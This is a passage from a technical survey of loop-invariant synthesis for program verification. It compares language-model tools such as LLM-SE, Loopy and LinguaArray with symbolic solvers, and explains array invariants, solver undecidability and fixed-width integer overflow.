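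Liu, Wu and colleagues' own tool, LLM-SE, solved 39% with one attempt and 43% with eight. Its model, CodeGen, has only 350 million parameters, but LLM-SE first executes the loop body symbolically several times, so the model can work from the resulting formulas instead of the program's text. In the example, w points directly to p after two iterations, there is one node between them after three, and there are two after four. The model replaces these formulas with the more general "a chain from w to p", and a solver checks each replacement. The researchers trained the model to do this on 200,000 synthetic examples, made by expanding the definitions of such predicates. Without this training, LLM-SE solved 8% of the programs, and CodeGen without symbolic execution solved none.

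The same approach might work for arrays. Executing the zeroing loop gives a[0] = 0 after one iteration, and a[0] = 0 and a[1] = 0 after two. A model could learn to generalize these facts to "a[k] = 0 for every k with 0 ≤ k ≤ i − 1". LIG-MM does not test this, because its predicates describe lists, trees and hash tables.

### Two tasks that look comparable

Neither of the two 2026 evaluations of symbolic tools on arrays compares them with language models. Frohn and Giesl compared LoAT only with other solvers. Lu and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out language models: models produce probable answers while their own method derives its results logically, models can invent false invariants, and the benchmark programs are probably in the models' training data.

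The risk of false invariants is a weak reason for excluding model-based tools, because Lu and colleagues check their own tool's output with Frama-C and could have checked a model's output that way too. Contamination is a more serious problem for public suites such as SV-COMP, but it may matter less for the openHiTLS functions, which do not come from a verification benchmark. The symbolic tool did not fully succeed on any of those functions, so a model-based tool might have done better on them.

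Most of the programs in that evaluation come from AutoSpec's suites, but the two papers' results are not directly comparable because they define success differently. On the 133 programs from the SyGuS competition, AutoSpec solved 114 and the symbolic tool 53. AutoSpec had to prove a given assertion, whereas the symbolic tool receives none and succeeds only if Frama-C proves every statement it generates. The SyGuS programs are also simple numerical loops, so even a fair comparison on them would not show which approach is better for arrays.

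### How quantified guesses go wrong

None of these studies counts the errors that models make in array invariants. The clearest documented case is a loop from FFmpeg, slightly simplified here, that counts how often each sound level occurs:

```
for (plane = 0; plane < nb_planes; plane++) {
    pcm = samples of this plane;
    for (i = 0; i < nb_samples; i++) {
        histogram[pcm[i] + 32768]++;
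    }
}
```

For the outer loop, GPT-4o proposed 0 ≤ plane < nb_planes. The guard guarantees this inside the loop body, but the last iteration raises "plane" to nb_planes, so preservation fails. ACInv's evaluation step corrected the upper bound to plane ≤ nb_planes. The same off-by-one error in the range of a "for all" would add a cell the loop has not yet processed.

Even the corrected bound does not describe the array's contents. The model also proposed that no element of "histogram" is negative, which adds nothing because the elements are unsigned integers. A full invariant would be that each element has grown by the number of samples so far whose value equals its index. Since the index comes from another array, the changed elements do not form a range, which makes this loop hard for symbolic methods too.

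*Missing index bounds.* The studies contain no example of this error in a quantified guess, but a loop that finds a maximum shows why it matters:

```
// before the loop: n ≥ 1, i = 1, m = a[0]
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] > m) { m = a[i]; }
    i = i + 1;
}
// to prove: m is the largest of a[0], ..., a[n - 1]
```

Lu and colleagues' tool recognises such loops and fills in a fixed template with two clauses. The first is that a[k] ≤ m for every k with 0 ≤ k ≤ i − 1, and the second is that m = a[j] for some j in the same range. Both are inductive, but they do not prove the assertion without i ≤ n. For example, the state n = 1, i = 2, a[0] = 0, a[1] = 5, m = 5 satisfies both clauses, but the loop would stop there with m equal to a[1], which is outside the array.

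The bound is necessary because of the "there exists". If i were larger than n, a "for all" clause would still imply the assertion, since it would cover more cells than required, but a "there exists" clause would not, since the element could be in one of the extra cells. The two clauses would also differ on entry if the loop started at i = 0, because the range would be empty, making the "for all" clause true and the "there exists" clause false.

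*Missing links between loops.* Suppose a program sets a table to zero, with an outer loop over the rows and an inner loop over the cells of row i. The outer invariant is that all rows before i contain only zeros. The inner loop also writes to the table, so its invariant must also state that the earlier rows are still zero. Otherwise, the checker cannot use this fact when the inner loop ends, and the outer invariant fails the preservation check.

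ACInv may make this error more likely because it prompts the model for the inner invariant before the outer one. Gemini 3 Flash made this error on the extended Euclidean algorithm, which has no arrays, when it left the clause a ≥ 0 out of the outer loop's invariant.

Models sometimes write invariants that the verifier cannot use. In Le-Cong and colleagues' tests, the most frequent reasoning error was using JML's notation for sums and products. A loop that adds up an array needs a sum in its invariant, but the verifier cannot reason about sums written in this notation. An expert would define a function for the sum of the first i elements, state that including the next element adds a[i], and prove supporting lemmas. The model's invariant contains the right idea, but not in a form that leads to a proof. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o alone often produced an accurate description in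 ordinary language instead of a formula.

Error messages help with some of these failures. Le-Cong and colleagues gave three models a description of each error, advice and an example, and the models repaired 79% of the failed loop invariants in the first rounds. The share of refuted or invalid answers fell from over 50% to under 30%, but the share of verified programs rose only from 16% to 20%. More than half of the programs must therefore have ended without a verdict. They found that this usually happens when a specification lacks details that the proof needs, which suggests that repair often turned a wrong answer into an incomplete one.

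### When the postcondition gives the invariant away

Array invariants might be easier to guess than polynomial ones because they often repeat the wording of the postcondition. Replacing n with i in the zeroing loop's postcondition gives the invariant. The same replacement gives both quantified clauses for the maximum loop, and the bound still missing, i ≤ n, resembles the loop guard. But nothing in the text of Knuth's factoring program resembles its main equation.

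The increment loop is consistent with this view, even though its postcondition does not mention the unchanged cells. Its precondition states that a[k] = b[k] for every k from 0 to n − 1, and replacing 0 with i gives the clause about those cells. A model that adapts both conditions could therefore find the whole invariant without working out what the loop does.

The resemblance can also mislead a model, because copying the zeroing loop's postcondition without changing n to i gives a candidate that fails on entry for any array that is not already all zeros. Models copied assertions in many of the timed-out guesses that Wei and colleagues examined, though that sample was not limited to arrays.

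For other loops, adapting the conditions is not enough. Selection sort moves the smallest remaining element to position i in each iteration. Its postcondition is that the whole array is sorted, and replacing n with i gives the statement that the first i elements are sorted, which is true but not inductive. If i = 1 and the array is [5, 1], the first element alone is sorted, but the next iteration leaves the array as it is and extends the range to both elements. The missing clause, which appears in neither the precondition nor the postcondition, is that no element before position i is larger than any element from i onwards.

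One of Diffy's nested loops is harder still. Its postcondition is A[j] = 2N, while its outer invariant has A[j] = k + N for the cells before k and A[j] = k for the rest. To get k + N from the postcondition, a model would have to write 2N as N + N and replace only one N with k. The value k for the remaining cells comes from counting how many times the inner loop has run.

These examples suggest that models should do well when the conditions already contain the invariant and worse when the proof needs another relation. A suite could test this by separating array loops into these two groups and giving each model the same loops with and without the postcondition. Existing studies group loops by control flow or data type, which cannot separate the two cases.

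## Correct invariants that the checker cannot confirm

A tool counts a program as solved only after its checker confirms all three conditions. If the checker runs out of time on a valid condition, the tool records a failure even though the guessed invariant was correct.

For 10 of the 71 programs that Loopy failed to solve in 2023, GPT-4 had found a correct invariant that Frama-C rejected. Kamath and colleagues suspect imprecise reasoning in the solver and believe that Frama-C could be made to handle these cases. Some of the invariants contain remainders, for example, which Z3 supports. LORIS allowed 5 seconds per condition. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* traces a few of LORIS's failures to how Frama-C handles C features such as conversions to unsigned integers.

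A wrongly rejected invariant can also mislead the model. LORIS receives only "success" or "failure" for each condition, so it treats a timeout like a mistake and prompts the model to revise the invariant even when it is correct. VerIbmc distinguishes undecided clauses from disproved ones. One version scores four prompt styles by the clauses they produce. A proved clause adds 0.6, a disproved one subtracts 0.3, and an undecided one adds 0.1 because it may still be right.

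### Products of integer variables

Some conditions stay out of reach however long the solver runs. In this loop, u, v and w can be any integers, with no limit on their size:

```
// before the loop: flag = 0
while (unknown()) {
    u = any integer;  v = any integer;  w = any integer;
    if (u*u*u + v*v*v + w*w*w == 42) { flag = 1; }
}
// candidate: flag = 0
```

The candidate is inductive exactly when 42 is not the sum of three cubes. Nobody knew whether 42 was such a sum until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three cubes that add up to it, so the candidate is not inductive. The numbers they cubed have 17 digits each, so no checker would have found this counterexample in 5 seconds.

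The test in the loop could contain any other polynomial equation. A checker that could decide every such candidate invariant could therefore decide whether any given polynomial equation has an integer solution. Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this, in work that Matiyasevich completed in 1970.

A solver that tries all integer values will eventually find a counterexample to any false polynomial condition, so it could in principle refute every wrong candidate of this kind. The search never ends if the condition is valid, and no solver, whatever its method, can confirm every correct candidate.

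Algorithms can decide all polynomial conditions over the real numbers, but the complete methods take doubly exponential time in the worst case. A condition that holds for all real numbers also holds for all integers, so a solver can try the real version first. But some conditions hold only for integers. In the cube program, the guard n < m preserves n ≤ m for integers but not for real numbers. With n = 0 and m = 1/2, one iteration gives n = 1, which is larger than m.

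*Using GPUs and LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems* (Brix, Walczak and colleagues, 2026) presents a numerical search that runs on graphics processors, with code written by a language model to speed up the calculations. The search can find real values that satisfy a formula but cannot prove that none exist. Such a method might therefore help to refute wrong invariants, but it cannot confirm correct ones.

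### Checking equations by division

When the candidate invariant consists of equations, the tool can instead substitute the loop's updates into each equation and test whether the result belongs to the ideal that the candidate's equations generate. In Cohen's cube program, each iteration replaces n by n + 1, x by x + y, y by y + z, and z by z + 6.

Suppose a model guesses only x = n³, written as x − n³ = 0. After one iteration, the left-hand side becomes

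x + y − (n + 1)³.

Dividing by x − n³ means replacing x by n³, which leaves the remainder

n³ + y − (n + 1)³ = y − 3n² − 3n − 1.

The remainder is not zero, so the check fails. Setting it to zero gives the companion equation that the guess lacks, y = 3n² + 3n + 1. If the tool adds this equation to the candidate, the division leaves no remainder and x = n³ passes.

The companion equation needs a check too. Its left-hand side becomes

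y + z − 3(n + 1)² − 3(n + 1) − 1,

and replacing y by 3n² + 3n + 1 leaves z − 6n − 6. This is the third equation, z = 6n + 6, which passes without further help because z + 6 − 6(n + 1) − 6 is again z − 6n − 6. All three equations hold on entry, where n = 0, x = 0, y = 1 and z = 6.

Two failed checks have turned an incomplete guess into the full set of equations. An SMT solver would have returned a counterexample such as n = 0, x = 0, y = 5, and the model would still have had to work out the formula for y from it.

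A zero remainder proves that an equation holds after the iteration, but a nonzero remainder does not always disprove it. For example, x² = 0 implies x = 0, yet dividing x by x² leaves a remainder of x. This problem does not arise with the cube program's three equations, because any remainder contains only n.

Division also cannot confirm inequalities, such as the clause n ≤ m that the cube program needs. That clause is linear, so a tool could send it to an SMT solver and use division only for the equations.

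### Choosing indices for a "for all"

For arrays, the solver has to choose the right indices. To check preservation for the loop that sets an array to zero, it looks for a state in which the invariant holds before an iteration and fails afterwards. It might proceed as follows:

1. If the invariant fails afterwards, some cell from 0 to i is not zero. The solver calls its index c.
2. If c = i, the iteration has just written 0 to that cell, which is a contradiction.
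3. If c ≠ i, the iteration has left the cell alone, so the old a[c] is not zero either.
4. The invariant says that a[k] = 0 for every k from 0 to i − 1. Setting k = c gives a[c] = 0, which is again a contradiction.

The condition is therefore valid. Step 4 is an instantiation, which replaces the variable of a "for all" with a particular term. One instantiation is enough here, but the solver has to pick c out of infinitely many possible indices.

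Most solvers make this choice with a technique called E-matching. The solver takes a pattern from the quantified statement, such as a[k], and looks for matching terms in the rest of the formula. Here a[c] matches once step 3 has introduced it. Another technique, model-based instantiation, builds a trial assignment of values and looks for an index where the quantified statement fails. The solver then adds the instance for that index and tries again.

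Both techniques can miss the index needed for the proof. Lv, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* that auxiliary variables and nested array terms often hide it. When E-matching runs out of matches without finding a contradiction, an untried index could still produce one, so the solver can neither confirm the condition nor offer a reliable counterexample, and it returns "unknown". In other cases, each instance creates a new match, and the solver runs until it times out.

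### The array property fragment

In *What's Decidable About Arrays?* (2006), Bradley, Manna and Sipma define a class of statements for which a finite list of indices is always enough. An array property has the form "for all indices k, if G then V", possibly with several quantified indices. It must follow these rules:

- G, the index guard, compares quantified indices with each other or with expressions that contain none of them. It may use only ≤, =, "and" and "or".
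- In V, the value constraint, a quantified index may appear only as the position of an array read, such as a[k].
- One array read may not supply the position for another, as in a[p[k]].

The array property fragment consists of these statements, statements without quantifiers, and their combinations with "and", "or" and "not". The solver can collect all the indices it needs from the formula. For the preservation check above, they are 0, i − 1, i, i + 1 and c. If the instances for these five indices contain no contradiction, a real counterexample exists. The solver never returns "unknown", provided it can decide statements about the array elements.

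Many of the array invariants in earlier examples belong to the fragment, but small changes can take a statement outside it:

| Statement | In the fragment? |
|---|---|
| a[k] = 0 for 0 ≤ k ≤ i − 1 | yes |
| a[k] = b[k] + 1 for 0 ≤ k ≤ i − 1 | yes |
| a[j] ≤ a[k] for 0 ≤ j ≤ k ≤ n − 1 | yes |
| a[k] ≤ a[k + 1] for 0 ≤ k ≤ n − 2 | no, because of k + 1 |
| a[k] = k for 0 ≤ k ≤ n − 1 | no, because k appears outside an array read |
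| a[p[k]] = 0 for 0 ≤ k ≤ i − 1 | no, because one read is inside another |
| for every k there is a j with a[j] = b[k] | no, because "there is" depends on "for every" |

The formulas in the third and fourth rows both mean that an array is sorted, and they are equivalent for integer indices. But with the third row's formula, the solver can prove that the first element is at most the last, a[0] ≤ a[n − 1], just by setting j = 0 and k = n − 1.

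In the fourth row's version, setting k = 0 gives a[0] ≤ a[1]. The new term a[1] leads to k = 1, which gives a[1] ≤ a[2], and so on. Ten instances connect at most 11 cells, but n can be any size, so no finite number of instances is enough. The proof needs induction on the index, which instantiation does not provide. Bradley, Manna and Sipma prove that the fragment becomes undecidable if it allows even k + 1 as an index.

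The version with k + 1 can work well when a proof compares only neighbouring cells. For example, if a loop sets a[i] to a[i − 1] + 1, the preservation check needs few instances. This version causes problems when a proof has to compare distant cells, so a model can guess a correct invariant and still fail because of how it wrote "sorted". A tool could avoid this by rewriting the guess before checking it, or by prompting the model for the version with two indices.

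### Using a model to help the checker

A language model can also suggest the indices. Lv and colleagues built LinguaArray, which has a model propose terms to substitute into the "for all" statements in a formula and passes the resulting instances to an SMT solver. Poor proposals waste time but cannot lead to a wrong answer, because each instance follows from the original formula. If the instances contradict each other, the original has no solution.

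LinguaArray also looks for solutions, using extra constraints that the model suggests, such as i ≠ j, to narrow the search. Any solution found this way also satisfies the original formula. If neither approach gives an answer after ten rounds, the solver spends the remaining time on the original formula.

Lv and colleagues tested the tool with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1,015 formulas from SMT-LIB, the standard collection of solver benchmarks. Each formula had a time limit of 1,200 seconds, including the model's response time. A checker confirms an invariant by showing that the negated condition has no solution, so the table separates "no solution" answers from "has a solution" answers. The random version uses the same procedure but chooses terms and constraints at random.

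| Solver | Shown to have no solution | Solution found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 28 | 113 | 141 |
| Z3 with random proposals | 50 | 386 | 436 |
| Z3 with LinguaArray | 164 | 537 | 701 |
| cvc5 | 41 | 280 | 321 |
| cvc5 with random proposals | 58 | 387 | 445 |
| cvc5 with LinguaArray | 165 | 494 | 659 |
| cvc5, competition settings | 155 | 233 | 388 |

Z3's total rises almost fivefold, but random proposals also produce more than half of that gain. The model matters more for formulas without a solution, where random proposals raise Z3's count only from 28 to 50.

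With its competition settings, cvc5 runs several strategies in turn, without a language model, and shows that 155 formulas have no solution, only 10 fewer than the best result with LinguaArray. Lv and colleagues chose their standard cvc5 settings to solve the most formulas in total, a criterion that favours finding solutions. Better solver settings might therefore bring most of the same benefit for confirming invariants. LinguaArray's largest gain is in finding solutions, which would help a tool reject wrong guesses.

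LinguaArray is also slow by the standards of invariant tools. Combined with Z3, it averaged 77 seconds per solved formula, while Z3 alone averaged 0.8 seconds on the much smaller set it could solve. The test formulas did not come from the suites used to test how well models guess invariants, so LinguaArray's effect on those scores is unknown.

Another option is to give the solver hints. Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, removed the intermediate assertions and lemmas that people had added to verified programs to help the provers. The verification conditions were still valid, but on the examples supplied with Why3, the success rate of its strongest automatic method, which combines five provers, fell from about 99% to about 62%. Confirming a correct invariant may thus require supporting facts that are not part of it.

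Xu and colleagues also had models write the proofs in the proof assistants Isabelle, Lean and Rocq. They selected 600 conditions that were hard for automatic provers, and the best model proved 2.08% of them at the first attempt. The general-purpose models tested included o4-mini, which is now old, so current models may do better.

### Machine integers

An invariant can be correct for unbounded integers but wrong for the fixed-width integers a program uses. An unsigned 8-bit integer holds values from 0 to 255, and larger results wrap around, so 256 becomes 0. Signed overflow has no defined result in C, and a verifier may report it as an error.

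Polynomial equations with integer coefficients still hold when numbers wrap around, because reducing numbers after each addition and multiplication gives the same result as reducing them only at the end. In an 8-bit version of the cube program, the seventh iteration gives x = 343 − 256 = 87. Computing 7 · 7 · 7 with 8-bit numbers also gives 87, so x = n³ holds here too.

Inequalities can fail when integers overflow. In this program, n ≤ x always holds with unbounded integers, but with 8-bit integers, n = 8 gives x = 512, which wraps around to 0.

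Overflow can also make an invariant that uses division false. The equation 6n = z − 6 still holds after overflow, but n = (z − 6)/6 does not. At n = 43, z should be 264 but wraps around to 8 (modulo 256). Then 6 · 43 = 258 wraps around to 2, which equals z − 6, but integer division of 2 by 6 gives 0 instead of 43.

Wrap-around also means that "x = 0 or y = 0" can no longer be written as x · y = 0. In 8-bit arithmetic, 16 · 16 = 256 wraps to 0, although neither factor is zero.

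When integers have a fixed number of bits, a program without arrays of arbitrary length has finitely many states, so every condition on its variables is decidable, including those with products. But two 32-bit variables already have 2⁶⁴ combinations of values, and checking a condition with several multiplications can still exceed any practical time limit.

Pirzada and colleagues show how much a score depends on whether the checker treats integers as bounded or unbounded. They set aside 21 of their 520 programs because overflow was unavoidable, so no invariant could make ESBMC accept them. Of the 431 programs that VerIbmc solved with GPT-OSS-120B, 14 passed only when ESBMC treated integers as unbounded. Pirzada and colleagues counted these 14 because the competing tools also assume unbounded integers.

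### How far a better checker would move the scores

The number of unsolved programs limits what any improvement to the checker could add:

| Tool and suite | Solved | Most that a perfect checker could add |
|---|---|---|
| Loopy with GPT-4, 469 programs | 398 | 10 |
| LORIS with five models, 50 nonlinear programs | 44 to 47 | 3 to 6 |
| CLOVER with GPT-5.1, 366 linear and nonlinear programs | 355 | 11 |
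| CLOVER with GPT-5.1, 54 multiphase programs | 35 | 19 |

Only Loopy's figure counts invariants that researchers found to be correct. The other figures include every failure, whatever its cause, so the real gains would be smaller. With 10 more programs, Loopy would have solved 408, still fewer than UAutomizer's 430.

The largest number in the table is probably the most misleading. The multiphase loops that Wang and colleagues discuss in detail use additions, comparisons and remainders after division by a constant. Such conditions are decidable for unbounded integers. The documented failures come from wrong constants and missing cases, so a better checker would mostly reject the same guesses on these loops.

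On nonlinear loops, a better checker could help symbolic tools more than model-based ones. If Z3 timed out on some of the correct invariants that UAutomizer exported, a better checker would raise UAutomizer's score of 29 and narrow the gap to CLOVER's 44.

Array loops may gain the most from better checking, but nobody has measured how much. Verification ended without a verdict for many of the Java programs that Le-Cong and colleagues tested, but either incomplete specifications or weak solvers can cause this. Researchers could separate the two causes by saving every rejected invariant and checking it again with a time limit of several minutes and more than one solver configuration.
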